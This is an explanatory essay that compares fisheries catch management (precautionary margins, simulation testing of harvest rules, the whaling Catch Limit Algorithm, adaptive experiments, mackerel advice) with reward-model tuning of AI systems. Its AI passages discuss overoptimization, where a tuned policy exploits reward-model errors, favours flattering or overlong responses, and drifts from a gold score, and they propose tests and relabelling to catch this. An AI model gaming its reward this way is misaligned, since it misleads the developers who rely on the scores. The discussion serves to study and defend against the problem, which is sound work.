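The West Coast groundfish fishery, whose catch includes rockfish, soles and sablefish, is a test of how expensive caution can be. Regulators declared several of its stocks overfished around 2000 and imposed strict rebuilding plans. The stocks recovered so well that NOAA once called their recovery the "comeback of the century".

Ray Hilborn, who has also disputed the findings of Edgar and colleagues, argues that the recovery cost too much. In an email quoted by Saving Seafood (2026), he says that without the rebuilding plans, fleets would have earned $886 million more and the stocks would still have rebuilt, though more slowly. The figure is revenue, so it leaves out the cost of catching the extra fish. It must also depend on a model of how the stocks would have responded, because nobody tried the alternative. If that model overestimated the stocks'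 productivity, the stocks might not have rebuilt without the plans. And the figure measures the cost of rebuilding plans, which are much stricter than the margins for uncertainty that apply to healthy stocks.

Those margins continue to draw complaints, because catch limits for several important species have fallen since the council began raising σ as assessments age. Between 2020 and 2025 the limit fell by 17% for petrale sole, 58% for canary rockfish and 68% for shortspine thornyhead. The council and federal staff attribute the declines to both the new σ and new assessments. The new assessment is clearly the main reason for thornyhead's lower catch limit, because the overfishing limit itself was much lower after 2023, while the gap between the two limits narrowed.

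Most of the limits do not directly restrict the fleet. In 2024, crews caught less than half the limit for 31 of the 42 stocks and groups of stocks. A low limit on one species can still keep boats away from others that live alongside it. In 2015, a single large haul of canary rockfish put one vessel so far over its quota that it could not fish under the quota system until 2017. An assessment completed in 2015 had already supported a higher limit, but the rules did not allow the council to raise it before the next two-year period. More frequent updates would have eased this restriction without shrinking the margin.

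Evidence from around the world favours active management. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) examined assessed stocks that supply about half the world's marine catch and found that, on average, they were growing and had reached their target levels. In regions with less developed management, harvest rates were about three times as high and stocks about half as abundant. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported a similar contrast in 2025. It classed 64.5% of the world's marine stocks as sustainably fished, but 92.7% of those in the Northeast Pacific, which includes most of the US West Coast.

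These comparisons are imperfect because regions with strong management also tend to be richer, and because stock assessments can show recoveries that later disappear, as they did for North Sea sole. But the average assessment bias is too small to explain a threefold difference in harvest rates. There is strong evidence that limiting catches helps stocks recover, but much weaker evidence on whether a P* of 40% is better than 45%, because the regions differ in far more than the size of their margins.

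## Testing the decision rule by simulation

A limit, a margin and a stopping rule may each look sensible alone and still work badly together. Fisheries scientists can check for this before they risk a real stock by running the whole procedure on simulated fisheries, a method they call management strategy evaluation. A management strategy consists of the data that managers collect, how they analyse them, and the harvest control rule they apply. Scientists in South Africa were the first to choose a real fishery's rule this way, for anchovy in the 1980s.

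### How the simulation works

Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, describe good practice. Managers first state their goals in measurable terms, such as a chance of at most 5% a year that the stock drops below a fifth of its unfished size. Scientists then build several operating models, each a complete simulated fishery that could plausibly be the real one. For each of them, a program repeats the following steps:

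1. It generates survey results and catch records from the true simulated stock, with realistic errors such as missed fish or unreported landings.
2. It runs the stock assessment on those flawed data, without access to the true stock.
3. It applies the harvest control rule to the assessment and sets a catch limit.
4. It removes the fleet's catch, which may exceed the limit.
5. It adds a year's growth and deaths to the true stock and starts the next year.

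Each run simulates decades of fishing, and scientists do hundreds or thousands of runs with different random errors. They test every strategy on the same sequences of errors, so that none does better by luck. They then compare the strategies on average catch, how much the catch varies from year to year, and how often the stock falls to a dangerous level.

A small example uses the earlier Schaefer stock, without the random errors. Its carrying capacity is 1,000,000 tonnes, and its managers believe that r is 0.4. The table shows the long-run yearly catch under four rules in four possible worlds, with the biomass in brackets, both in thousands of tonnes. The sloped rules allow no fishing when the estimated biomass is below 200,000 tonnes and the full rate when it is above 400,000.

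| Rule | Managers are right | r is really 0.2 | Surveys show twice the true biomass | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest rate of 20% | 100 (500) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Harvest rate of 10% | 75 (750) | 50 (500) | 100 (500) | 0 (0) |
| Sloped, up to 20% | 100 (500) | 44 (333) | 60 (182) | 24 (143) |
| Sloped, up to 10% | 75 (750) | 50 (500) | 100 (500) | 30 (182) |

Managers who tested only the first world could not tell the fixed 20% rate from the sloped 20% rule, although the fixed rate destroys the stock in the other three worlds. The sloped 10% rule reduces the catch by a quarter if the managers are right, but it is the only rule that performs tolerably in all four worlds. Even under this rule, the stock ends up slightly below the limit when both errors are present.

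More plausible models should count more when choosing a rule. Punt and colleagues recommend choosing the rule mainly by its performance on a reference set of the most plausible models, then checking it on a robustness set of unlikely but possible ones. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) ranks the plausibility of each assumption as high, medium or low, and gives a scenario the rank of its least plausible assumption. It ignores low-ranked scenarios. For the others, it sets in advance the conservation results a rule must achieve.

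### Shortcuts and rare events

Running a full assessment in every simulated year can take a lot of computing. For Alaskan pollock, 100 simulations of 45 years took more than three weeks on a fast desktop computer. Many scientists therefore skip the assessment and add random error to the true biomass. But when ICES compared this shortcut with a full simulation in 2008, a different harvest control rule performed best under each method. Of 18 evaluations that ICES later reviewed, only four had simulated the actual assessment.

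Simulations also estimate the risk of rare events poorly. If the true risk of collapse is 5%, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 10,000 runs the standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the simulated worlds may all share an error that more runs won't correct. Rochet and Rice (2009) titled their critique *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation: ignorance disguised as mathematics?* Punt and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They advise against setting limits such as a 0.1% chance of overfishing, and consider the method much better at ranking strategies than at predicting absolute risks.

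### The whaling commission's algorithm

The IWC voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, partly because scientists could not agree on safe catch limits. Its scientific committee then spent more than eight years developing a new procedure, according to IWC's *The 'moratorium'*. The core of the procedure is the Catch Limit Algorithm, which needs only past catches and occasional estimates of whale numbers.

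The algorithm fits a simple population model with three unknowns: the stock's productivity, its present size as a share of carrying capacity, and the bias of the surveys. For any given values of these, Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, give the catch as

catch = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

Here μ is the productivity, D is the stock as a share of carrying capacity and P is the number of whales. The catch is zero if D is 0.54 or less. If μ is 0.02 and the carrying capacity is 100,000 whales, for example, the formula allows a catch of 888 whales from a stock of 74,000, but only 384 from a stock of 64,000. Because the three values are uncertain, the algorithm calculates a probability distribution of catches and picks a point near its middle.

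The algorithm also gives the surveys far less weight than a statistician normally would. It multiplies the variance of each survey estimate by 16, so a standard error of about 20% counts as one of about 80%. Its designers did this to make the catch limits more robust. They judged the rule by its results over many simulated decades, so its internal model did not have to be the best available description of whales.

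A model that forecasts better can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a lightly fished Schaefer stock stays close to 900,000 tonnes, with a true r of 0.4 and K of 1,000,000. Model A has an r of 0.8 and a K of about 947,000. Model B has the correct r but a K of 1,100,000.

| | Growth at 900,000 tonnes | Recommended harvest rate (r/2) | Result of using that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 36,000 tonnes | 20% | Maximum sustainable yield |
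| Model A | 36,000 tonnes | 40% | Stock shrinks toward zero |
| Model B | 65,000 tonnes | 20% | Maximum sustainable yield |

Model A forecasts next year's stock more accurately when the current stock is between 850,000 and 950,000 tonnes, so anyone choosing a model by its forecasts would pick it. But those forecasts test growth near the current biomass, and the decision depends on growth at a much lower biomass. The creative writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues may show a similar problem, since policies trained with the judges that agreed more often with the gold model were usually worse.

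Aldrin and colleagues tested five versions of the whaling algorithm in 33 scenarios, many of them from the original trials. They ran each scenario 100 or 400 times over 300 simulated years, varying these assumptions:

| Assumption | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 99%, 60%, 30% or 5% of carrying capacity |
| Largest sustainable catch | About 0.6%, 1% or 4% of the whales a year, not counting calves |
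| Surveys | Accurate on average, 50% too low or 50% too high; every 5 or 10 years |
| Records of past catches | Complete, or half the true number |
| Sudden die-offs | None, or a halving of the population about every 50 years |
| Carrying capacity | Constant, or doubling or halving over 100 years |

The two most aggressive versions looked similar in the base case, where the typical population settled at 69% of carrying capacity under one and 66% under the other. But Aldrin and colleagues thought the 66% version might push the population too low in six of the harder scenarios, including all three in which surveys counted 50% too many whales.

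The simulations ran for 300 years because the original 100 had been too short. The three traditional settings were meant to leave the population at 60, 66 or 72% of carrying capacity after a century. But whale populations change so slowly that they were still growing at that point, and after 300 years they had reached 73 to 76% under all three settings. The shorter test had therefore understated the margin of safety. In AI tuning, a test that ends before the gold score peaks could miss a later decline.

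The original trials also did not test the algorithm across a range of rates of movement between populations. Martien, Gregovich and Punt point out in *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure* that most covered a single population, or two that never exchanged members.

The IWC adopted the procedure in 1994 but did not put it into force (Hammond and Donovan, 2024). Member countries first wanted an inspection scheme to ensure that whalers kept to the limits, and their negotiations were deadlocked by 2006. Norway nevertheless applies the algorithm to minke whales, and Japan has used the Norwegian code since it restarted commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019. The Fisheries Agency of Japan also published limits for fin whales in 2023, along with an outside panel's review. Both countries have used the 60% setting,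 which allows the largest catches of the three settings. A few decades of use can't yet confirm the simulations, because a whale population may need centuries to settle.

### Southern bluefin tuna

The international commission that manages southern bluefin tuna also used simulation to choose its procedure, which it adopted in 2011. The procedure uses a simple population model to smooth two indices of abundance, then sets the catch limit from the result. The commission wanted a 70% chance that the stock would recover to 20% of its unfished size by 2035.

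To calculate that chance, scientists had to combine results from a set of operating models. Punt and colleagues report that scientists agreed more easily on a set than on a single best model. But the answer depends on which models they include. Suppose five equally weighted models give chances of 95, 90, 80, 60 and 30%. The average is 71%, which passes. Dropping the most pessimistic model raises it to 81%, while dropping the most optimistic one lowers it to 65%, which fails. The average also hides the fact that the plan would probably not work under one of the five models.

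The scientists developing the procedure at first overlooked the possibility that fleets had caught far more tuna than they reported. Punt and colleagues conclude from this case that no procedure should run for many years without review. The stock has nevertheless done well. The commission's 2020 assessment put it at about 20% of its unfished size, 15 years ahead of the deadline. This is encouraging but does not prove that the procedure caused the recovery.

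### Harvest rules designed by reinforcement learning

In a management strategy evaluation, people propose the rules and use simulation only to rank them. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) also used a program to search for the rules. The study simulated walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta lakes. Its model tracks 20 age classes and includes a 2.5% chance each year of a brood 10 to 30 times the usual size.

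The learned rule was a small neural network that set each year's harvest rate. One version received only a survey estimate of biomass. Another also received the average weight of the surveyed fish, which helps distinguish many small fish from a few large ones. Both measurements had random errors of about 10%. The researchers trained the networks on 6 million simulated years, which took less than two hours, and compared them with simpler rules in 500 runs of 1,000 years each.

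| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Large fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default sloped rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Sloped rule with optimized settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, biomass only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, biomass and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Each column has its own scale, and higher scores are better. The steady-catch score raises each year's catch to the power of 0.6, so one huge catch counts for less than several moderate ones with the same total.

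The networks did no better than the best simple rules at the first two goals. When only large fish counted, the network that received average fish weights beat the next best rule by about 30%. It largely stopped fishing after a very large brood appeared, waited roughly 8 to 15 years for the fish to grow, and then caught as much as three quarters of them in a year.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the network's advantage. A constant harvest rate is essentially a special case of a sloped rule, so a well-optimized sloped rule should score at least as high. In the last column it scored 8% lower, which suggests that the search missed better settings. The researchers also trained and tested every rule on the same population model. A strategy of waiting for large broods could do much worse if such broods were rarer or if the young fish died before they grew. The network is therefore a promising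 candidate for a management strategy evaluation, but it has not yet had one.

Another approach makes the rule cautious while optimizing it. In *Optimal harvesting policy for biological resources with uncertain heterogeneity*, Yoshioka (2023) chose the fishing plan for ayu, a Japanese river fish, that performs best under the most damaging plausible error in the fish's assumed growth. A penalty based on KL divergence keeps that error from being unrealistically large by limiting how far the world is assumed to differ from the model. In AI tuning, a KL penalty limits changes to the policy instead. Yoshioka's method protects only against errors in the growth assumptions, not against problems such as unreported catches.

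### A test for tuning pipelines

Developers could test a tuning pipeline in much the same way, with gold reward models in place of simulated fish stocks. Published experiments cover parts of such a test:

| Part of the test | Equivalent in AI tuning | Closest published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible truths | Gold models that reward different things | Karwowski and colleagues varied the true reward, but in very small simulated worlds |
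| Flawed data | Preference labels with random errors and shared biases | Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of labels at random, and Aouad and colleagues about a third |
| The whole procedure | Labelling, reward model training, policy tuning and the decision to stop | Coste and colleagues trained reward models and policies, but compared ways of scoring, not rules for stopping |
| Worst result | Lowest gold score across all the simulated worlds | None of these language-model experiments, since each used one gold model |

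Shared biases matter more than random label errors. Developers can simulate these biases by adding a bonus to the gold score of, say, longer or more flattering responses before choosing the winner of each comparison. They then judge the tuned policy by the gold score without the bonus.

A full test could follow these steps, which adapt fisheries practice and which nobody has yet validated for AI tuning:

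1. Choose several gold models built from different base models and preference data. Set one or two aside for the end.
2. List the main uncertainties, such as the gold model, the bias in the labels, the number of comparisons and the kind of prompts. Four uncertainties with three settings each make 81 combinations. Changing one at a time from a base case needs only nine, plus a few combinations that seem especially dangerous.
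3. In each world, generate the labels, train the reward model, tune the policy and run the held-out checks exactly as in the real project. The stopping rule may use only information that the real developers would have.
4. Run each world with several random seeds, past the point where any rule would stop, and save the policy at regular intervals. Rules that differ only in when they stop can then share the same runs. With nine worlds and five seeds, 45 runs are enough to compare any number of them.
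5. Tune one policy directly on the gold score in each world. If a rule performs badly even then, there is probably a fault in the code or the rule.
6. Reject any rule that leaves the policy worse than it started in a plausible world. Compare the remaining rules by how far they fall short of the best saved policy in each run. The lowest raw score alone can mislead, because in some worlds no rule can achieve much.
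7. Test the chosen rule on the gold models set aside in step 1. Its earlier results are subject to the optimizer's curse.

Running 45 tuning runs on the largest models would cost too much. Developers could use smaller models, but they would have to assume that the ranking of the rules stays the same at full size. As with the ICES shortcut, they can check that assumption by repeating a few runs at a larger scale.

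The simulation should also model how people apply the rule. Punt and colleagues report that in some fisheries, the gap between the advised catch and the actual catch mattered more than every other uncertainty. The evaluation of the Norwegian herring plan did not model this gap. A developer could simulate a team that ignores the first stop signal, or acts on it several hundred steps late, and see which rules still work.

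Even a wide range of gold models leaves out much of what can go wrong. They are all language models, so they may share mistakes, and none of them reproduces how people's judgments change after months of using a persuasive system. A more capable policy may also find a flaw that nobody thought to simulate.

Fisheries managers prepare for such surprises with an exceptional circumstances provision, which states when they may override the procedure. ICCAT (2023), the commission for Atlantic tunas, called for one when it adopted a procedure for Atlantic bluefin, even though the simulations included stocks that were depleted within the first ten years. A developer could record the ranges of held-out scores, response lengths and KL divergences seen in simulation, and pause the real run if any of these measures leaves its range.

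## Updating the model while optimizing

Simulations can show which decision rule copes best when several models of a fishery are plausible, but finding out which model is right requires data from the real fishery. Much of that data comes from fishing, so the catch managers set affects what they learn. Adaptive management means managing a resource in a way meant to increase knowledge of it. According to *Adaptive management where are we now*, C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed the idea in the mid-1970s. Holling's book on it appeared in 1978 and Walters's in 1986.

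Most fishery managers learn passively. Scientists pick the model that looks best, managers set the catch as if it were true, and a year later they repeat the process with more data. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, points out that this approach relies on mistakes or outside events to reveal how a stock responds. For example, fishing in the North Sea declined during the First World War, and the effect on the stocks showed that overfishing was real. In active learning, managers vary the harvest on purpose to tell rival models apart.

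### Two models with the same record

Suppose a stock of 500,000 tonnes has long yielded 100,000 tonnes a year at a harvest rate of 0.2. Two Schaefer models fit this record perfectly. In the slow-growth model, r is 0.4 and K is 1,000,000 tonnes. In the fast-growth model, r is 0.8 and K is about 667,000 tonnes. The table shows what each predicts in the long run, in thousands of tonnes:

| Harvest rate | Slow growth: biomass | Slow growth: yearly catch | Fast growth: biomass | Fast growth: yearly catch |
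|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 750 | 75 | 583 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 333 | 133 |

Doubling the harvest rate would increase the catch by a third if growth is fast, but destroy the stock if growth is slow. As long as managers keep the rate at 0.2, both models predict the same survey results, so another 20 years of data would not help managers choose between them. A chance disturbance would help, because the stock would make up about 60% of a small shortfall each year if growth is fast but only 20% if it is slow.

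Managers could instead change the harvest rate for five years. Halving it would let the stock grow to 685,000 tonnes under slow growth and 583,000 under fast growth. Doubling it would shrink the stock to 231,000 or 340,000 tonnes, respectively. If they surveyed the stock every year, with independent errors of about 20%, and then chose the model that fit better, they would choose correctly about 71% of the time after halving the rate and 91% after doubling it. Doubling the rate is more informative but also more dangerous, since it could shrink the stock by more than half.

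A one-year trial would not distinguish the two models, because both predict the same growth at 500,000 tonnes and their predictions start to differ only in the second year.

### The North West Shelf experiment

Australia tried active learning on its tropical North West Shelf, where Taiwanese trawlers had fished since 1972. Between the early 1960s and 1983, emperors and snappers fell from 40–60% of the fish by weight to about 10%. Threadfin breams and lizardfish rose from about 10% to 25%, and the total weight of fish hardly changed. The change in species mattered little to the Taiwanese fleet, which could sell all of these fish for similar prices, but a small Australian trap fishery depended on emperors and snappers.

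Sainsbury compared four models of the change. In two of them, emperors and snappers declined because they were unproductive. In the third, the fish that had increased were suppressing them. In the fourth, trawl nets had removed the sponges and corals where emperors and snappers lived. Photographs gave the fourth model some support, because emperors appeared in 2.1% of the photographs that showed large seabed animals and in 0.3% of the rest. But all four models fitted the past data, so Sainsbury gave each a probability of 25%.

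The first three models all recommended the same amount of trapping, so there was no point in paying to tell them apart. The habitat model recommended trapping three times as hard. Sainsbury calculated what several plans would be worth to Australia on average, allowing for the chance that the trap fishery would never expand:

| Plan | Expected value (millions of Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
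| Switch to traps at once | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling and surveying for five years, then choose | 35.6 |
| Stop all fishing for two years, use traps for three, then choose | 37.4 |
| Do the same on half the shelf and keep trawling on the other half | 40.6 |
| Learn the right model immediately | 45.8 |

Surveys added almost nothing when the fishing stayed the same. Perfect knowledge would have improved on an immediate switch to traps, and the experiment on half the shelf achieved half of that improvement. But most of the gain over continued trawling came from trying traps at all.

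The authorities closed one zone to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open. They acted partly for other reasons, and never formally adopted adaptive management as policy. Fish increased in the closed zones. In 1988 Australian trawlers moved in, which the analysis had not anticipated.

Keesing, Althaus and colleagues followed up the experiment in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (2021). They surveyed 100 sites in 2017 and found sponges about as dense as in 1963. Across the region, seabed life had recovered to within a few percent of its estimated pre-trawling level. Both this recovery and the widespread increase in fish that live among sponges and corals fit the habitat model.

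Other results for fish were less clear. Fish biomass rose significantly in an area where trawling had remained fairly heavy, but not in one where managers had banned it. Keesing and colleagues suspect that the closed area could never support much seabed life. With only a few large zones, a difference between the places themselves can easily look like an effect of fishing.

### Why few experiments go ahead

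The shelf was a good place for an experiment because the existing fishery was worth little, its fleet could fish elsewhere, and the fish were short-lived enough to respond quickly. Few fisheries have all these advantages.

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997), written by one of the founders of adaptive management, reviewed 25 planning exercises over 20 years. Only seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* later counted more than 100 attempts, most of which never produced an experiment. A broader review, *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), found 1,336 articles on the subject but only 54 projects claimed as examples of it, 13 of which had published monitoring data.

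One reason is that an experiment often means a smaller catch now in return for an uncertain gain later, and managers must also pay for years of monitoring. Decision makers may not want to admit that they are unsure, and few people are willing to do the long work of organizing a trial. Walters also accuses researchers and agencies of protecting their existing programmes. He describes conflicts between conservation goals too, such as when restoring an ecosystem would harm an endangered species that had done well under the old management.

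Many agencies kept improving their models instead of experimenting. Walters argues that this cannot replace an experiment, because each added detail means more numbers to estimate from the same poor data. Small trials can mislead too. Walters and Hilborn proposed reducing fishing for sockeye salmon across the whole of Canada's Fraser River to see whether stocks would rebuild. Government biologists preferred to change fish numbers at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that this would not show whether a larger population would spread back into abandoned sites, which might account for much of the gain.

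Even a legal duty to experiment may not be enough. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, cites California, where the law required an adaptive approach to marine reserves. Many people helped choose the sites, but there was little commitment to finding out whether the reserves worked.

### Acting before scientists agree

Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993) argue in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* that scientists will never agree on the right model, so managers who cannot experiment cannot rely on consensus instead. Every fishery is a new system without a control, and natural swings in abundance hide overfishing until it is severe. Scientists still disagree about past collapses, including that of the Peruvian anchoveta.

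People who profit from fishing can use this disagreement. When California's scientists recommended a limit on sardine catches, the industry found other scientists willing to say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. Ludwig and colleagues also describe a ratchet, in which good years attract investment in boats and bad years bring subsidies that keep those boats fishing. They advise managers to act before there is a consensus, and to prefer actions that are reversible, informative and likely to work under several hypotheses.

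The ecological economist Robert Costanza endorsed their principles in *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability* (1993) and called his only objection a quibble. A more serious problem is their claim that people "inevitably" overexploit resources, since their own article describes record salmon catches in Alaska after managers let more fish spawn. Hilborn, one of the three, later wrote *Moving to Sustainability by Learning from Successful Fisheries* (2007), which contrasts academics who see almost universal failure with scientists who see many failures but also numerous successes.

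The successes show that managers can limit fishing, but not that scientists will agree in time. On the North West Shelf, the state authorities saw merit in Sainsbury's plan while the federal authorities at first found the existing fishery acceptable, but the authorities still closed the zones. It is harder to decide how far to act on an estimate that may soon change.

### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

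Several governments share Northeast Atlantic mackerel but have no agreed long-term plan for the whole stock. Each September, ICES advises on the total catch. The first three figures below come from its advice sheet *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (ICES, 2023) and later editions (ICES, 2024, 2025). The last comes from *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026).

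| Year | Largest advised catch (tonnes) | Change from the previous advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 739,386 | |
| 2025 | 576,958 | −22% |
| 2026 | 174,357 | −70% |
| 2027 | 352,938 | +102% |

News reports made the same advice sound very different by comparing it with different figures. The Independent's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse* (2025) gave the 70% cut, but also a 77% cut from the 755,143 tonnes that ICES expected fleets to catch in 2025. A year later, Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, reported the 102% rise, while NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reported an 11% cut. The 11% cut is probably from the expected catch in 2026. If so, fleets were on course to take about 397,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice the amount advised for that year.

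Catches from this stock normally exceed the advice. The governments dispute their shares and set their own quotas, and FiskerForum quotes ICES as saying that the excess has averaged 39% since 2010.

The advised catch doubled, which exaggerates the change in the stock. In 2025 ICES estimated that spawning biomass was below Blim, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025). ICES therefore advised a catch low enough to give the stock a 50% chance of being back above Blim in 2027. The 2026 assessment put the stock at 3.2 million tonnes, above the precautionary level. Near a limit, even a modest change in the estimate can change the advice a lot. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) reported that the stock was doing slightly less badly than expected but was still overfished.

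Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, told Strong that the improvement vindicated the 2026 catch limit set by the states in the fishery. The improvement is weak evidence for that, because part of it may come from a revised estimate rather than new fish, and a later assessment may revise the estimate again. Nobody knows how large the stock would be if fleets had kept to 174,357 tonnes. The new estimate also does not prove that the 70% cut was necessary.

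There has been some progress toward a common policy. In the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom said they wanted a long-term strategy in place before setting the 2027 limit. In June 2026 the EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland agreed to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit (Perishable News, *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel*, 2026). Supermarkets were still calling for a long-term solution in October (Sturgeon, *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*, 2026).

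### Relabelling and retraining in rounds

AI developers can update a reward model in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, people choose the better one in each pair, and the developers train a new reward model and use it to tune the policy.

The new labels should include the tuned policy's own responses, because tuning produces more of the responses that the reward model overrates. In the earlier three-output example, the original policy produces the overrated output C only 2% of the time. A developer who labels 100 of its responses would expect to see about two Cs and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. With best-of-100 sampling, 87% of the responses are Cs.

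However, if both responses in each pair come from the best-of-100 sampler, three quarters of the pairs will compare one C with another, and the reward model will learn nothing from them. Pairing each of the sampler's responses with one from the original policy solves this, since about 85% of the pairs will then compare a C with an A or a B. Developers should also keep the old comparisons, which show that A is better than B.

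Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for tuning against a reward model trained on human preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human judges.

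With the first reward model, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. This was true even when the reward model was trained only on the latest round's comparisons. That model had no more data than the first one, which suggests that labeling responses from a tuned policy helped.

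Keeping the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of this advantage may come simply from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, and one round here supplied about half that number. A developer who has hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain less.

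Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later training little to learn from. Starting from a blend of old and new policies improved the average score steadily but did not fix the runs that had overoptimized badly. A better reward model therefore may not repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged, so developers should save the original policy.

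### Choosing which responses to label

Human labels are expensive, so developers should use them on comparisons that could change what they do next. Suppose two reward models fit the existing data equally well. For one pair of responses, the first model gives response 1 a 90% chance of being chosen and the second gives it 30%. If people choose response 1, the probability that the first model is right rises from 50% to 75%. If they choose response 2, it falls to 12.5%. If both models had given response 1 an 80% chance, the label would not have helped distinguish them, just as steady fishing could not distinguish the two fishery models.

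Developers can find useful pairs by training an ensemble and looking for pairs on which its members disagree. This misses errors that all the members share. Developers should therefore also label a random sample of the tuned policy's highest-scoring responses, because further tuning will make similar responses more common.

Developers can also tune one copy of the policy harder than any version they would release, and label its responses. In the three-output example, quality peaks at best-of-four, where only 8% of the responses are Cs. A best-of-100 copy produces Cs 11 times as often, so the error is much easier to find. Doubling the harvest rate was also the more informative experiment in the fishery example, but it put the stock at risk, whereas developers can study an overtuned copy in isolation and then delete it. These suggestions are inferences from the fisheries work and the examples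 here, and Wolf and colleagues did not test them.

### Errors that remain after an update

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy scores began to diverge from the gold scores again once the policy moved far beyond the responses used for training. Updating removed errors the policy had already reached, and further optimization led it to others.

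Suppose new labels correct the score for C in the three-output example, so that best-of-100 sampling returns A almost every time. Suppose there is also a fourth output, D, which is bad but has the highest score, and which appears once in a million responses. If the developer labels 100 responses from the best-of-100 policy, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them is D. If the good results then lead the developer to draw a million responses instead of 100, the sampler will return D 63% of the time. The update made it safe to draw 100 responses, but gave no evidence about drawing a million.

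Updating also cannot correct mistakes that the judges keep making. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label every round and measure the result, so their experiment could not reveal the gold model's errors. New feedback can also add an error, as user ratings probably did in the GPT-4o update. A developer therefore needs some judgments from outside the labelling process in every round. Once those judgments become training data, the developer has to collect new ones to check the next policy.

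## Where the comparison fails

Few authors have compared fisheries management with AI tuning directly. The nearest comparison comes from ecologists and computer scientists who want to use AI to manage nature. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two methods have almost the same structure. In both, a decision maker acts on a system, observes the result and adjusts its rule for acting. The paper mainly considers what reinforcement learning could do for environmental managers.

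The fisheries record does not support the broad claim made in *The North Atlantic Cod Collapse*, an anonymous Orange Pill Wiki page that treats the cod as a warning about AI. The page argues that managing complex systems by optimization causes failures that only management for resilience can anticipate. But in 1991 Canada's fisheries minister set the northern cod limit at nearly twice the target catch, so the government was not following its own optimization. And lingcod on the US Pacific coast recovered under a plan based on maximum sustainable yield, which is itself an optimization target.

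### Undoing a mistake

Fishing depletes the stock that people value, while tuning leaves people's preferences mostly unchanged. In the earlier Schaefer example, a fixed catch that was too high caused larger losses each year until the stock ran out in year 15. The harm from an oversized divergence budget does not compound in this way. If a developer tunes the same original policy to the same divergence fifteen times, the last result should be about as bad as the first. A fixed limit is therefore less dangerous in tuning than in fishing, as long as each run starts from the original policy.

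Developers can also restore a saved version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days. But this does not undo what people did on the model's advice or recover files an agent deleted. The fisheries case for wide margins therefore applies more to releasing a model than to training one.

### Why some stocks do not recover

In the Schaefer model, each tonne of fish grows fastest when the stock is smallest, so a depleted stock rebounds once fishing stops. Real fish may do worse at low numbers, for example because they can't find mates or because predators take a larger share of them. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and fisheries scientists call it depensation. Hilborn, Hively and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance*, model it by multiplying a stock's growth by

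1 − 0.5^(B/B₅₀)

where B is the biomass and B₅₀ is the biomass at which half the females find a mate. The table applies this to the earlier Schaefer stock, with r = 0.4, a carrying capacity of 1,000,000 tonnes and a B₅₀ of 100,000:

| Biomass (tonnes) | Yearly growth without the Allee effect | Yearly growth with it |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20% | 19% |
| 200,000 | 32% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 18% |
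| 50,000 | 38% | 11% |
| 25,000 | 39% | 6% |

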